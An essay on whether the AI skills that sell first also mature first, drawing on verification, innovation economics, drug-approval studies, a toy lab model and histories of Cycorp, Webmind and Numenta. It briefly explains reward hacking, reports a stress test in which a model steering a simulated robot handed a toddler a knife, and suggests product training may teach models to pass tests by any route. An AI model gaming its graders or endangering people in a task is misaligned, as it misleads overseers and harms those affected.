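# Revenue-side applications and the order in which general AI capabilities mature

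## The question and the terms it needs

Most groups that want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do most intellectual work about as well as people, pay for the research by selling narrower products such as search, coding tools, chat assistants, and drug discovery. Customers want some AI skills more than others, and the skills have not all appeared at the same time. The question is whether the skills that sell first also become dependable first. The answer matters for safety because some skills are dangerous and others protect people from danger.

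AI's skill at a kind of work does not always match the size of the market for it. The two do match in software. AI writes code well, and *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports an estimate by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that businesses spent $34.0 billion on AI coding tools in 2026, 7.7 times the previous year's figure. (Menlo has invested in Anthropic, one of the two biggest sellers.) But AI systems now also solve open problems in research mathematics, and there is almost no market for theorems. Cleaning, carrying and assembling things make up an enormous market, and AI is still poor at them. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a test in which language models steered a simulated robot, no model finished with any laundry in the washing machine.

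### Products, capabilities and maturity

A *revenue-side application* is a product or service that a group aiming at AGI sells to pay for its research. The definition depends on the seller's aim, so a coding tool counts if it comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, but not if it comes from a firm that only wants to sell coding tools. OpenAI was aiming at AGI before it had such a product. Merchant (2024), in *AI Generated Business*, recalls an event in the spring of 2019 at which the journalist Connie Loizos asked Sam Altman, who ran the company, how it planned to generate revenue. Merchant sums up the arrangement in a chapter title, "Marketing AGI, Shipping Commercial AI". Revenue can now cover most of a laboratory's costs. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in that amount in the first half of 2026 and had an operating loss of $693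 million, so sales covered about 96% of its operating costs.

A *general capability* is a skill that an AI can use across many kinds of work, such as planning a long project or following a chain of reasoning, whichever product it first appears in. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, defines AGI as the ability to automate the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level, including months-long projects. A company could therefore reach AGI in METR's sense while its robots still couldn't do simple physical tasks such as folding a towel. Robotics is a useful comparison because it is a big market that no one strictly has to serve to reach AGI.

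*Maturity* is the point at which an AI does a kind of task reliably enough for real work. A first demonstration can come much earlier. Newman (2026), in *15 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, warns that a robot video may show the one success in a hundred attempts, in a scene arranged to avoid whatever the robot can't handle. Proper trials are better evidence, and they can show that a skill is still between first demonstration and maturity. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that humanoid robots from the company Figure completed 56% of household trials in 30 unfamiliar homes, counting only fully finished tasks. A version without Figure's dataset of human behaviour completed 9%. The robots are well past a staged demonstration, but they aren't reliable enough for real housework.

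How reliable a skill must be depends on how much damage a failure does and who catches it. A programmer can run the tests and discard a bad patch, but a broken plate can't be undone. Two skills can therefore have the same success rate even though only one is reliable enough.

Maturity also depends on the setting, so it makes little sense to call a model mature without naming both the task and the place. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson et al., 2026) tested five of Anthropic's Claude models in six everyday situations, once as written hypotheticals and once with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written version, but when controlling the robot, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so the 30% rate does not predict how often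 this would happen in real kitchens, but the gap between the written and simulated results is hard to explain away.

The *order of maturation* is the sequence in which different skills reach maturity.

### How developers train and test a language model

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers (parameters) that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. In *pretraining*, developers run a huge body of existing text through the network and gradually adjust the parameters to raise the probability of the word that actually comes next. Formally, they minimise the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the true next word. Pretraining gives the model broad knowledge but doesn't prepare it for any particular task. In *reinforcement learning*, which follows, developers have the model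 attempt a task many times, score each attempt with a grader, and adjust the parameters to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. The grader may be a program that runs tests on code, an answer key, or a second model trained to predict which replies people prefer. Because the grader only approximates what the developers want, a model can learn to exploit it and score well without doing what they intended, which researchers call *reward hacking*.

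Commercial pressure probably affects reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, more than pretraining. Newman points out that language models had a vast stock of existing text to learn from, including a substantial fraction of all books ever written. People wrote that text for other purposes, so pretraining largely follows what they happened to write down, which includes plenty of code and mathematics and very little about how hard to grip a wet glass. Reinforcement learning needs tasks and graders, and a company with limited staff has to choose which ones to build.

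A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them, so that people can compare models. The robot test from Artificial Analysis has ten tasks. For each one, a model gets five practice episodes, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested in ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. Full success earns 100 points, partial progress earns fewer, and the final score is the average. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 71.0 but fully succeeded in only 61 of its 100 episodes. The other 39 earned about 26 points each on average. The final score also hides differences between tasks, since the same model was perfect on a toy piano and did very poorly with laundry. A benchmark score therefore measures performance on particular tasks, under a particular scoring rule, after a set amount of practice. Artificial Analysis describes some of the robot skills,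 including walking to a goal, as "already mature", but this means mature in a simulator, which is a lower standard than real work.

A *verifiable task* is one whose result a program can check cheaply, such as code with tests or a formal proof. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, starts from how far the cost of checking can differ from the cost of solving. A sudoku takes a while to solve and moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, and finding out whether it benefits people takes years. Wei names five properties that suit a task to training:

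- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- a check takes seconds
- many checks can run at once
- the check tracks real quality closely
- the checker can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them

Willison (2025) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy on the same idea. Karpathy emphasizes practice, saying the model has to be able to start afresh, make many attempts, and be rewarded for the good ones. Code and mathematics fit both lists, but housework fits neither very well because each attempt with a real robot takes time and someone has to reset the room afterward.

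### Four explanations of the order

The simplest explanation is *demand*. Companies put researchers, computing power and custom-built training tasks where customers will pay, and skills improve where the effort goes. If that is right, research spending on a skill should rise before the skill improves, a weak skill should improve once a market for it appears, and skills with no market should stay weak. Research mathematics is hard to explain this way because few customers pay for it. A defender can answer that a famous theorem also impresses investors and recruits. That may well be true, but if any skill can count as indirectly in demand, no result could count against the explanation. Physical work poses the opposite problem, since a market has long been expected but the skills still lag. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite a Wall Street analyst who told *Time* in 1983 that the real market for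 personal robots was ten years away, and similar forecasts have followed ever since. But forecasts don't show what companies actually spent, which is the fair test of the explanation.

*Tractability* is how much a skill improves for a given amount of effort, regardless of its market value. Ready-made data and easy checking both raise it. Wei even proposes a "verifier's law", under which the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. If tractability sets the order, jumps in skill should follow technical events such as a new training method, dataset or checker, and market size should have little effect on when they happen. Skills with no market should mature as early as equally tractable skills that sell. Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that improves solutions by repeatedly guessing and checking. One of its problems, finding the smallest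 hexagon that will hold eleven unit hexagons, has all five of Wei's properties but no obvious customers.

Wei's general evidence for the law is weaker. Wei observes that nearly all popular benchmarks of the past ten years were easy to verify, and that AI has solved most of the benchmarks researchers have proposed. But as Wei also notes, tasks that are hard to check seldom become popular benchmarks, so there are few of them to compare with. The same bias affects any attempt to infer the order of maturation from benchmark scores, since the skills with good scores to plot are mostly the checkable ones. Wei also calls the relationship "proportional", but nobody has made the measurement needed to show that.

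Much of the most valuable work is not easy to verify, according to Wing VC's investor guide *How AI Learns Tasks It Can't Verify*. If lucrative tasks were always easy to check, the effects of demand and tractability would be impossible to tell apart. The two causes still overlap, because demand can increase tractability. Wei notes that people can make a task easier to check by doing work in advance, such as writing thorough test cases for a coding problem. A company might pay for those test cases because coding products sell.

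*Spillover* is improvement in one skill caused by training for another. A model that practises finding bugs may get better at finding the weak step in any long argument. A skill with no market can therefore mature as a by-product, and should do so at about the same time as the skill the company paid for, or soon after. How much it improves should depend on how much the two skills have in common, not on market size. Training for coding might be improving mathematics, or the reverse. Robotics may be another case. Bhamidipaty and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI's Astra, a general-purpose model, beat the best specialised robot-control models at handling objects. Broad pretraining could explain that result just as well as training for any particular product, and dates and sales figures can't distinguish between the two explanations. That requires an experiment that trains a model on one skill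 and measures another.

Causation may also run the other way, with a skill selling because it has matured. Rojas' account of the coding market fits this fairly well. Anthropic's models ranked at or near the top of coding benchmarks from 2024, and spending jumped later, as engineering teams built their review processes around a tool that worked and then found switching a nuisance. If so, revenue should lag behind capability, since buyers need time to notice, test and adopt a tool. Skills with no market could mature early or late, and sales data would not show which.

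A lag in revenue does not refute the demand explanation, however. Companies invest because they expect sales, so demand can steer research toward a capability before it exists or brings in any revenue. Testing the explanation requires knowing when companies invested in the research, which they rarely publish.

Karpathy (2026) attributes the unevenness of language models to both verifiability and economics. On this view, coding should mature early because it has both advantages, so its progress is almost no evidence of which mattered more. Skills with only one of the two are more informative. AI is far further ahead in mathematics, which can be checked but lacks customers, than in housework, which has customers but is hard to check. That favours tractability as the explanation, but these are only two cases, and they differ in more than verifiability. Robots are also held back partly by their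 hands. Newman reports that companies have packed thousands of touch sensors into a robotic fingertip, but that none has made them survive heavy use.

### What the order could change

These explanations imply different ways to influence the order. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), an essay on which AI-driven changes will come first, treats technical requirements and investment as separate influences and argues that the order may be quite malleable. It proposes speeding up some changes relative to others, which is called *differential development* when the favoured technologies are protective. If demand mainly determines the order, a government could bring a protective skill forward by promising to buy it. If tractability matters more, the same money would do more when spent on datasets and graders for that skill, and a promise to buy might achieve little.

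Dangerous skills may arrive before the defences against them, because some are *dual-use capabilities*. For example, the skill of finding flaws in software is as useful to an attacker as to a paying customer. AI research may also speed up before safety research does. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reads "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, as the company's core business plan. If that reading is right, faster AI research is close to the centre of the field's commercial plans. Finally, training models for products may give them habits as well as skills, so a model that learned to please customers or pass their tests by any available route may keep doing so in work that nobody checks.

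## What economic theory predicts about which skills are built first

Economists have long debated whether profit or the available science determines what people invent. Jacob Schmookler argued that profit does, in a 1966 book with a chapter called "The amount of invention is governed by the extent of the market". Later theory includes both demand and tractability, and it is precise enough to show how large a market must be to make up for a hard technical problem.

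### Directed technical change

In theories of *directed technical change*, inventors choose which kind of technology to improve based on expected profit. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes two forces behind this choice. The *market-size effect* draws invention toward abundant inputs, because a tool that many workers can use has many buyers. The *price effect* draws invention toward scarce inputs, because the goods they produce are expensive, so a tool that increases output earns more per unit. An AI company choosing between a product for office clerks and one for chip designers faces both forces, since there are far more clerks but an hour of a chip designer's time costs far more.

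Which force wins depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, a measure of how readily buyers switch between two inputs when their relative price changes. Call the quantities of the inputs H and L and the elasticity σ. With existing technology held fixed, the profit from inventing for H, relative to inventing for L, is proportional to

(H/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

Suppose H doubles while L stays the same. Inventing for H becomes more attractive if the elasticity σ is above 1 and less attractive if it is below 1. If σ is 2, the exponent is one half, and inventing for H becomes about 1.4 times as attractive, because the extra buyers more than make up for the lower price of what H produces. If σ is 0.5, the exponent is −1, and inventing for H becomes half as attractive, because the price falls too far for the extra buyers to offset.

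The same reasoning suggests how spending might change once AI has made one kind of work, such as coding, cheap. If businesses can use extra software in place of other things, they will spend more on software as it gets cheaper, and money will keep going into coding. If they need software in fairly fixed proportions with something else, such as people to move goods around a warehouse, spending will shift to whatever is still scarce. The skills AI is worst at would then attract more research money as AI got better at everything else. So even a theory based only on demand doesn't predict that the skill that develops fastest at first will continue to do so.

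### The evidence from drugs

The best test of the market-size effect comes from medicine, where companies can aim research at a particular disease and a regulator records every new product. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, start from a model with room for both explanations. A dollar of research on drug type j produces new drugs at a rate δ_j, which is high where the science is easy. The company with the best drug of that type earns a profit π_j each year, in proportion to the size of the market, until somebody invents a better one. If better drugs arrive at rate n_j and the interest rate is r, being the leader is worth

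V_j = π_j / (r + n_j)

Companies keep starting research until a dollar spent brings back exactly a dollar, which means δ_j V_j = 1. Substituting one equation into the other gives

n_j = δ_j π_j − r

with no research at all if the right-hand side is negative. Market size and tractability multiply each other here. A huge market for a drug that nobody knows how to make can get no research, and so can an easy drug that nobody will buy. Which of the two explains more of the pattern depends on how widely each varies, and the algebra can't settle that.

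The effect is hard to measure because good drugs create their own markets, just as good coding tools do. Acemoglu and Linn got around this by using the ageing of the baby boom. They took spending on each type of drug by age group from household surveys of 1996–1998, held that pattern fixed, and multiplied it by the changing total income of each age group. The estimated market for contraceptives therefore grew or shrank with the total income of the age groups that used them, regardless of how good the contraceptives were. They then compared these estimates with approvals by the US Food and Drug Administration in 33 drug categories from 1970 to 2000. The approvals included 2,203 non-generic drugs, 442 of which contained a new active ingredient.

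A 1% larger potential market was associated with 3.8% more non-generic drugs and 3.5% more drugs with new ingredients, with standard errors of about 1.2 for both. Actual drug use also rose by about 4% for each 1% rise in the potential market, so these seemingly implausible effects fit a simple proportional rule in which 1% more actual use leads to roughly 1% more drugs.

The introduction of drugs with new ingredients responded more strongly to the size of the market five years ahead than to its current size, though the estimates are imprecise. Since research starts 10 to 15 years before approval, Acemoglu and Linn conclude that companies respond to expected market changes 10 to 20 years in advance. Demand would also have to work through expectations in AI if it steers research before there is anything to sell.

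The result holds after controlling for public research funding and earlier approvals in the same category, but it is less robust to other changes. Weighting categories equally rather than by spending lowers the estimate for non-generic drugs to 1.8, which is no longer distinguishable from zero. Excluding only antibiotics has much the same effect.

A bigger limitation in applying the study to AI is that it can't show whether demand matters more than scientific difficulty. Its statistical method gives each drug category its own baseline, which removes every lasting difference in difficulty. That is the right way to isolate demand, but the contrast between mathematics and housework in AI is mostly a lasting difference in difficulty.

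Later work found a much weaker effect. In *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation*, Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2014) studied worldwide sales from 1997 to 2007, using data on deaths from disease and national income to isolate the effect of demand. In their preferred estimate, a market 10% larger brings only 2.3% more new drugs, an elasticity of 0.23, and each additional drug requires about $2.5 billion in extra revenue. They compare this elasticity with Acemoglu and Linn's figure of 4, but that figure refers to potential markets, so a fairer comparison is with roughly 1. If a market doubles, the proportional rule predicts twice as many new drugs, while the lower estimate predicts 17% more.

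Dubois and colleagues offer several reasons for the small response. As a market grows, more companies enter and competition cuts their margins. Researchers use up the best ideas first, and regulatory approval has become more expensive. AI companies don't face a decade of clinical trials, so they can probably respond faster than drug companies. It is much less clear whether they respond more strongly, since they also face competition and use up their best ideas first.

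### The argument about the wrong kind of AI

What customers pay for a skill can differ from what the skill is worth to society. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo base their argument in *The Wrong Kind of AI?* on this gap. They distinguish *automation*, in which a machine takes over a task that people used to do, from innovation that creates new tasks in which people have the advantage. Economists often call technology that makes workers more capable *augmentation*. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) summarises their models as showing that automation displaces workers, that new tasks restore demand for them, and that innovation focused too heavily on replacing workers can hold down both wages and productivity growth.

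Private incentives may lean toward automation. Suppose a company pays a worker $30 an hour, the worker's next best job would produce $20 an hour, and a machine can do the work for $25 an hour. The company saves $5 by automating, but society spends $25 to free up labour worth $20. Taxes that fall more heavily on wages than on machines make the problem worse. The inventor of a new kind of job may earn little from it, because other employers can copy the idea. *Closer to Language than Steam* (2025) quotes a similar claim by the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, that there are "excess incentives for automation rather than augmentation".

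Competition could add to the pressure. In the model in *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), a company that automates keeps all the savings, while the drop in spending by workers who lose wages is spread across everyone who sells to them. Companies therefore automate more than is best for them as a group. The paper proves that more productive AI increases this excess automation, because a company with more productive AI can also take customers from its rivals. The proof applies directly only to businesses that use AI, but those businesses are the AI laboratories' customers.

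If wages and taxes push developers toward replacing workers, skills that replace workers should mature before skills that help them. Acemoglu gives the example of education, where developers automate grading when they could be helping teachers adapt lessons to each student. *The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023) quotes this example before disputing his argument. Grades are also much easier to check than good teaching, which would also favor automating grading first. An early lead for automated grading therefore wouldn't show that wages or taxes were responsible.

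Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb reply that automating one person's task can augment many other people, a point they also make in *Do we want less automation?* (2023). In their model, making a product takes equal amounts of a hard task, which only specialists do well, and an easy task, which anyone can do. Dividing the tasks between different people wastes some output, so before AI it is more profitable to hire only specialists, who do both. Once an AI does the hard task, anyone can do the job.

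In a made-up example, other work pays 0.3 an hour, dividing the tasks wastes 30% of output, and AI costs 40% of what remains. Before AI, a specialist earned between 0.6 and 1 for two hours. Afterward, competition for workers brings everyone's pay to 0.84, so the best-paid specialists lose and the newcomers, who used to earn 0.6, gain. If one worker in three was a specialist before AI, total pay in the trade rises from at most 1 to 2.52 per original specialist. But if everyone was already a specialist, as in the Acemoglu version that this model adapts, there are no newcomers to benefit, and AI can push wages down. The disagreement about harm is therefore largely about how many people were shut out of the trade before AI.

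Their real-world example is the London taxi. Drivers typically studied for three or four years to memorise the city's streets, and then digital maps gave the same skill to anyone with a phone. Taxi drivers' wages fell, and Uber and Lyft let millions of other people drive for money.

This reply has some force on wages, but it mostly doesn't answer the claim about research. Agrawal and colleagues agree that developers often use a human task as their template, but dispute whether this hurts workers overall. They do weaken the prediction by pointing out how hard it is to say whether a technology automates or augments, since some technologies, such as digital maps, did both. A forecast that automating skills will come first is of little use if nobody can tell beforehand which skills will automate and which will augment.

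### A small model of one laboratory

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. A laboratory has one unit of effort to divide among several skills. Skill i has a sales value v_i and a tractability a_i, and effort e_i improves the skill by a_i e_i^b. The exponent b is below 1, so each additional bit of effort achieves less than the one before. The laboratory divides its effort to maximize the sum of v_i a_i e_i^b.

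At the best split, moving a little effort from one skill to another gains nothing, so b v_i a_i e_i^(b−1) must be the same for every skill. Solving for effort gives

e_i proportional to (v_i a_i)^(1/(1−b))

With b = 0.5, effort is proportional to the square of v_i a_i, which is 81 (9²) for coding, 9 (3²) for robotics and 4 (2²) for mathematics.

| Skill | Sales value v | Tractability a | Share of effort | Gain | Gain if effort were equal |
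|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 3 | 3 | 86% | 2.8 | 1.7 |
| Robotics | 6 | 0.5 | 10% | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Mathematics | 0.5 | 4 | 4% | 0.8 | 2.3 |

If the laboratory put equal effort into each skill, mathematics would improve most because it is the most tractable. When the laboratory takes sales into account, coding improves more than mathematics. Robotics improves least, even though it has the largest market in the table. It improves less than it would under equal effort because the laboratory can earn more by working on code.

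This is because tractability both attracts effort and makes that effort more productive. Skills are ranked by a_i v_i^b, so when b is below 1, market size has a less than proportional effect. With b = 0.5, the robotics market would have to be 36 times as large as the coding market for the two gains to be equal. At the values in the table, robotics can't overtake coding for any b below 1, since its market is only twice as big and it is six times less tractable.

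Coding's lead over mathematics is more fragile and depends on b. If b is below about 0.16, extra effort achieves so little that mathematics stays ahead whatever customers want. The drug studies give a rough idea of b. In this model, a 1% rise in a skill's sales value raises its gain, relative to the other skills, by b/(1−b) per cent. The proportional rule from Acemoglu and Linn corresponds to b = 0.5, and the estimate from Dubois and colleagues corresponds to b of about 0.19. At 0.19, coding and mathematics are nearly tied, with gains of about 2.8 and 2.7. New drugs are a loose stand-in for AI skills, so these studies can't establish the true value of b, but they do show that two respectable estimates from the same industry can lead to quite different conclusions about how much revenue matters.

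Now suppose that work on coding also improves mathematics, by 0.3 for every 1 that coding gains. Mathematics rises from 0.8 to about 1.7, and the gap between the two skills shrinks from 2.0 to 1.1. If the laboratory plans for this spillover, it moves slightly more effort into coding (87% instead of 86%), because mathematics is worth so little to it. Mathematics would catch up with coding only if the spillover were about 0.7. The size of real spillovers has to be measured in training experiments.

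Gains also aren't the same thing as maturity, because some skills need a much larger gain than others before anyone can rely on them.

### What the model leaves out

Investors pay for expected future sales, so a laboratory that they fund would use expected sales for v. This helps robotics most, because so much of its market is still to come. If investors expect that market to become four times as valuable, so that v is 24, robotics gets 63% of the effort. Its gain is then 0.4, still the smallest of the three. Heavy investment in robots would therefore be good evidence that demand directs spending, but the order of maturation could stay the same.

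Investors will look only so far ahead. In the drug model, research done long before a market grows is a poor investment, because a rival will probably have improved on the result by then. Dubois and colleagues also note that if outside money costs a company more than its own cash, current revenue will affect how much research it does. A laboratory that funds itself from sales should then follow its current customers more closely than one whose investors are willing to wait for returns.

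Competition between laboratories can shift effort away from coding or towards it. If many laboratories sell coding tools, prices fall and each earns less from them. In the model, halving the value of coding cuts its share of effort from 86% to 61% and raises the shares of both other skills. But if customers mostly buy the best tool, the second-best earns little, and every laboratory has a reason to concentrate on the same large market, which would bring coding forward and delay everything else.

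Founders may want things that customers don't pay for, such as a famous proof or a system that can do research. The model represents this as a higher v for those skills. Mathematics overtakes coding once the laboratory values it at about 1.7 instead of 0.5, which is still well below the value of coding. Modest ambition can therefore reverse the order when the neglected skill is very tractable. Researchers' habits could have the same effect. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* argues that economic models treat the direction of technology as a response to prices or policy and seldom account for leaderboards, benchmark design, or what researchers can publish. These influences are easier to test than a founder's private aims because benchmark dates are public.

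The most awkward omission is that v and a affect each other. *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) models a worker who can spend an hour either doing a job or supervising an AI that does it. The AI is useful only if an hour of supervision yields more of the work than the worker could do alone. Even then, the worker adopts it only if it helps with something the job needs more of, which may differ from what fills the day. A programmer who mostly writes new code might care more about help with debugging. Near the point where adoption begins, a small improvement in the AI can bring in many users. So a skill's sales value can stay close to zero for years and then jump, and a laboratory that looks only at current sales would stop working on it too early.

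Customers' use of a skill can supply training data, which raises its tractability, a. If a for coding rises from 3 to 4 in the model, the gain in coding rises from 2.8 to 3.8, while the gain in mathematics falls from 0.8 to 0.6 as effort moves away from it. The skill that sells first pulls further ahead, and part of what later looks like technical ease is the result of earlier sales. By contrast, robots that can't reliably finish household chores will sell in small numbers and so collect little data about chores.

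## Companies that sold cognitive architectures

In the model above, founders can put part of their effort into something they care about but customers don't pay for. Several small companies have tried this with general intelligence. Each started from a *cognitive architecture*, a hand-designed framework of memory, reasoning and learning parts meant to support general intelligence. Each paid its staff by selling much narrower products, such as call-centre software or simulated fighter pilots, and none of them built AGI.

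The sales work may have pulled people away from the general project, or the architectures may have stalled anyway and the products just kept the companies alive. A firm that depended on customers in some years and on patient funders in others can help distinguish these explanations. If sales were the problem, its general project should have gone much better in the years when it didn't need customers.

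### Cycorp's hand-written common sense

Cycorp is the best test because its project has run for four decades and its founder talked fairly openly about where the money came from. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford, began the Cyc project in 1984 at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium that American technology leaders had set up to keep pace with Japan. Lenat thought AI programs broke down because they lacked common sense, meaning the facts that writers leave out because every reader already knows them, such as that somebody who owns a shirt probably owns its buttons.

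Cyc's staff wrote these facts in formal logic, one at a time. Lenat explained the method at a meeting of people who had built *expert systems*, programs that apply hand-written rules from specialists. The transcript is the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018). Suppose a package won't go into a suitcase because "it" is too big. To work out that "it" means the package, Cyc needs a rule that big things don't fit into small ones. Its reasoning programs chain such rules until they reach an answer. Some rules hold only in certain places, periods or stories, so the staff filed them under separate contexts and stopped trying to make the whole collection consistent.

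Cyc's developers planned to write rules by hand only until it had enough common sense to learn more by reading, and eventually by running experiments. Lenat (1995) called language understanding and automatic machine learning "free-lunch tactics" that the project had avoided while building its first stock of knowledge. Before the project began, the computer scientists Allen Newell, Marvin Minsky and Alan Kay each estimated that it would need around a million rules. By 2018 Cyc had about 25 million and still couldn't learn by itself. Lenat admitted that the team might never have started if it had known how big the job was.

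For the first ten years the project hardly had to sell anything. MCC's member companies contributed $40 million to $50 million, and in return received copies of the growing knowledge base and training for visiting employees. According to MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005), the project's managers had to report to MCC only once or twice a year. As MCC declined, Lenat spun the project off as an independent company, Cycorp. US defence and intelligence agencies provided half or more of its revenue from 1996 until about 2011. Large companies then replaced the agencies, and by 2018 were Cycorp's only source of income. Lenat estimated total spending up to then at about $200 million.

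Cycorp mostly sold help with finding and connecting information. It built "semantic maps" that let people search several databases with a single query, a store of facts about terrorist groups for the US government, and a tool that helped the Cleveland Clinic find heart patients for research. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes a system that flagged a possible case of insider dealing. The system made a real, though very small, common-sense inference that two people knew each other, based on an organisational chart showing that they had sat next to each other years before.

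Lenat gave two estimates of how far this work served the general project. In 2005 he said maybe half of the funding pushed Cyc in the direction it needed to go. In 2018 he said the balance between the original aim and paying the bills was "80/80, not 50/50", because much of the work did both. If 80% of the work advanced the general aim and 80% served customers, at least 60% must have done both. His example was a rule that pressure builds up behind a pinch in a pipe. Cycorp needed it for blood vessels at the Cleveland Clinic, and the staff wrote it broadly enough to reuse for oil wells.

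Employees' accounts are less favorable. Reed (2005), in *Development models*, a mailing-list post from inside Cycorp, says that sponsored projects determined what the company's roughly 50 staff worked on, although managers tried hard to choose tasks that also helped the AI goal. A former employee who posted on the forum Hacker News around 2019 as catpolice was much more critical. By this account, much of Cyc's output for customers came from algorithms that programmers had written for the particular project, and programmers hid the extent of this from managers. The account also describes many contracts as trials, in which a big company or a government agency would spend a few million dollars on a project that was unlikely to succeed. Revenue from such trials shows that customers were curious about a skill, but not that the skill was mature.

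Lenat and catpolice may both have been right about the same projects. Lenat was counting knowledge that Cycorp could reuse, while catpolice was looking at the code that produced the answers, and a single contract could yield both a reusable rule about pressure and a lot of throwaway code. Both also had reasons to lean the way they did. Lenat owned about 90% of the company and had spent most of his career on it, and catpolice left partly because they increasingly doubted that Cyc was a path to AGI. But catpolice's criticism is easier to believe because catpolice also credits Cyc with some big commercial successes, such as working out in seconds who in a large group had probably met, which would take people weeks.

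According to Lenat, Cyc had one reasoning program that could in principle work on any problem, and more than a thousand specialised ones for jobs such as balancing chemical equations. The general program was so slow that the staff eventually turned it off, though no customer had asked them to. Edward Feigenbaum, another expert-systems pioneer at the 2018 meeting, took this as support for his view that there is no general reasoning skill, just a great many special ones.

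The decade at MCC is also evidence against blaming sales for Cyc's slow progress. Around 1990 Lenat was still predicting that Cyc would be ready to learn by reading in about 1995, but it wasn't, even after ten years of secure funding. This evidence is good but not conclusive. The team spent part of the decade discovering that its original notation was too weak and re-entering its knowledge in a better one, so a second decade without customers might have gone faster.

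It probably wouldn't have gone fast enough. By 2018, according to Lenat, most of Cycorp's people were helping Cyc to understand language, and he expected it to be able to seek out new knowledge within five years. Revenue from customers was funding work on the skill the company lacked, but the skill still didn't mature. A paper that Lenat co-wrote in 2023, the year he died, described people still checking every new rule by hand. By then, neural networks trained on ordinary text, the approach he had dismissed for decades, were better at reading than Cyc.

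Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, puts the project's totals at about 30 million assertions (facts and rules), $200 million and 2,000 person-years, or roughly $7 per assertion and 15,000 assertions per person-year. The cost per assertion fell several-fold after about 2015, perhaps because a client's business rules are easier to write down than common sense. A system that learned by reading should eventually have needed hardly any extra labour to add knowledge, but Cyc never reached that point.

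Cycorp now markets "machine reasoning" for uses such as hospital operations and supply chains. The company says on its website that $100 million went into Cyc in the first decade, about twice Lenat's figure, which is a reason to be careful with company histories.

### Webmind and Novamente

Ben Goertzel, a mathematician turned AI researcher, wanted many kinds of thinking to share one memory. In the architecture of his company Webmind, separate processes for reasoning, language and learning all read and changed one large network of knowledge, so a pattern that one process found could help the others. The company sold two much narrower products, a system that used news and prices to predict financial markets and a program that sorted documents by subject.

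Webmind closed on 2 April 2001, after the dot-com crash. That month, Goertzel (2001) wrote in *Webmind* that between 1997 and 2000 the team had turned an incomplete design for "real AI" into a detailed one and written a large amount of the code. He still hoped to finish the system, so he had an obvious reason to stress its progress. His companion essay, *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (2001), is about taking the company bankrupt. Because the team never finished the system, the collapse is very little evidence of whether the architecture would have worked. It does show that a long project can fail when investors leave before the products can support it.

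Goertzel and some former colleagues started again the same year with Novamente, a smaller company that earned its money mainly from contracts. Its architecture again used a shared network, in which each item had numbers showing how likely it was to be true and how much attention it should get. A related company, Biomind, used some of the same learning methods to look for patterns in genetic data. Novamente also built virtual pets for online worlds, which learned tricks by copying a player's character and getting rewards.

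These products had little in common. Gene analysis mostly needed a way to search for good statistical rules, and a virtual dog needed a way to imitate movements. The central idea of Goertzel's design was that the parts of the architecture would help one another, but either job could use one part without testing that. The contracts may therefore have improved the parts while leaving the central idea almost untested, which is a less obvious diversion than lost staff time. In 2008 Goertzel's group released much of the system as an open-source project called OpenCog, which later moved into SingularityNET, an organisation Goertzel helped to found. He and his colleagues have since redesigned it as OpenCog Hyperon.

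### Adaptive AI, Numenta and Vicarious

Peter Voss founded Adaptive AI in 2001 to build a system that would learn continuously from its surroundings, as an animal does. After several years of research, the company turned its work into software that answered phone calls for businesses, which it sold as SmartAction. Call centres were a sensible market because callers keep asking for the same few things, and the software can pass anything it can't handle to a person. For the same reasons, a call-centre system can succeed without learning much that is new.

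Voss's career supports the idea that sales get in the way more clearly than that of any other founder here. He eventually left the call business and started another company to return to general research, but that company, Aigo, also sells conversational assistants to businesses. He may keep returning to customers because his project keeps needing money, which fits either explanation.

Numenta was under much less pressure. Jeff Hawkins, who had become wealthy as the inventor of the PalmPilot hand-held computer, started it in 2005 with Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George. Its architecture, *hierarchical temporal memory*, imitates the neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. The network learns sequences and constantly predicts the next input. When the input is very different from the prediction, something unusual has happened. Numenta applied this directly in Grok, a product that monitored a company's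 servers for odd behaviour.

Grok was one of the products in this group closest to its original architecture. Numenta could also afford to give it up, and in 2015 it licensed Grok to another company and concentrated on research. Selling Grok therefore doesn't explain why hierarchical temporal memory never became a general intelligence. Numenta later worked on making ordinary neural networks cheaper to run, and in 2024 it launched the Thousand Brains Project, an open research effort based on a newer version of Hawkins' theory.

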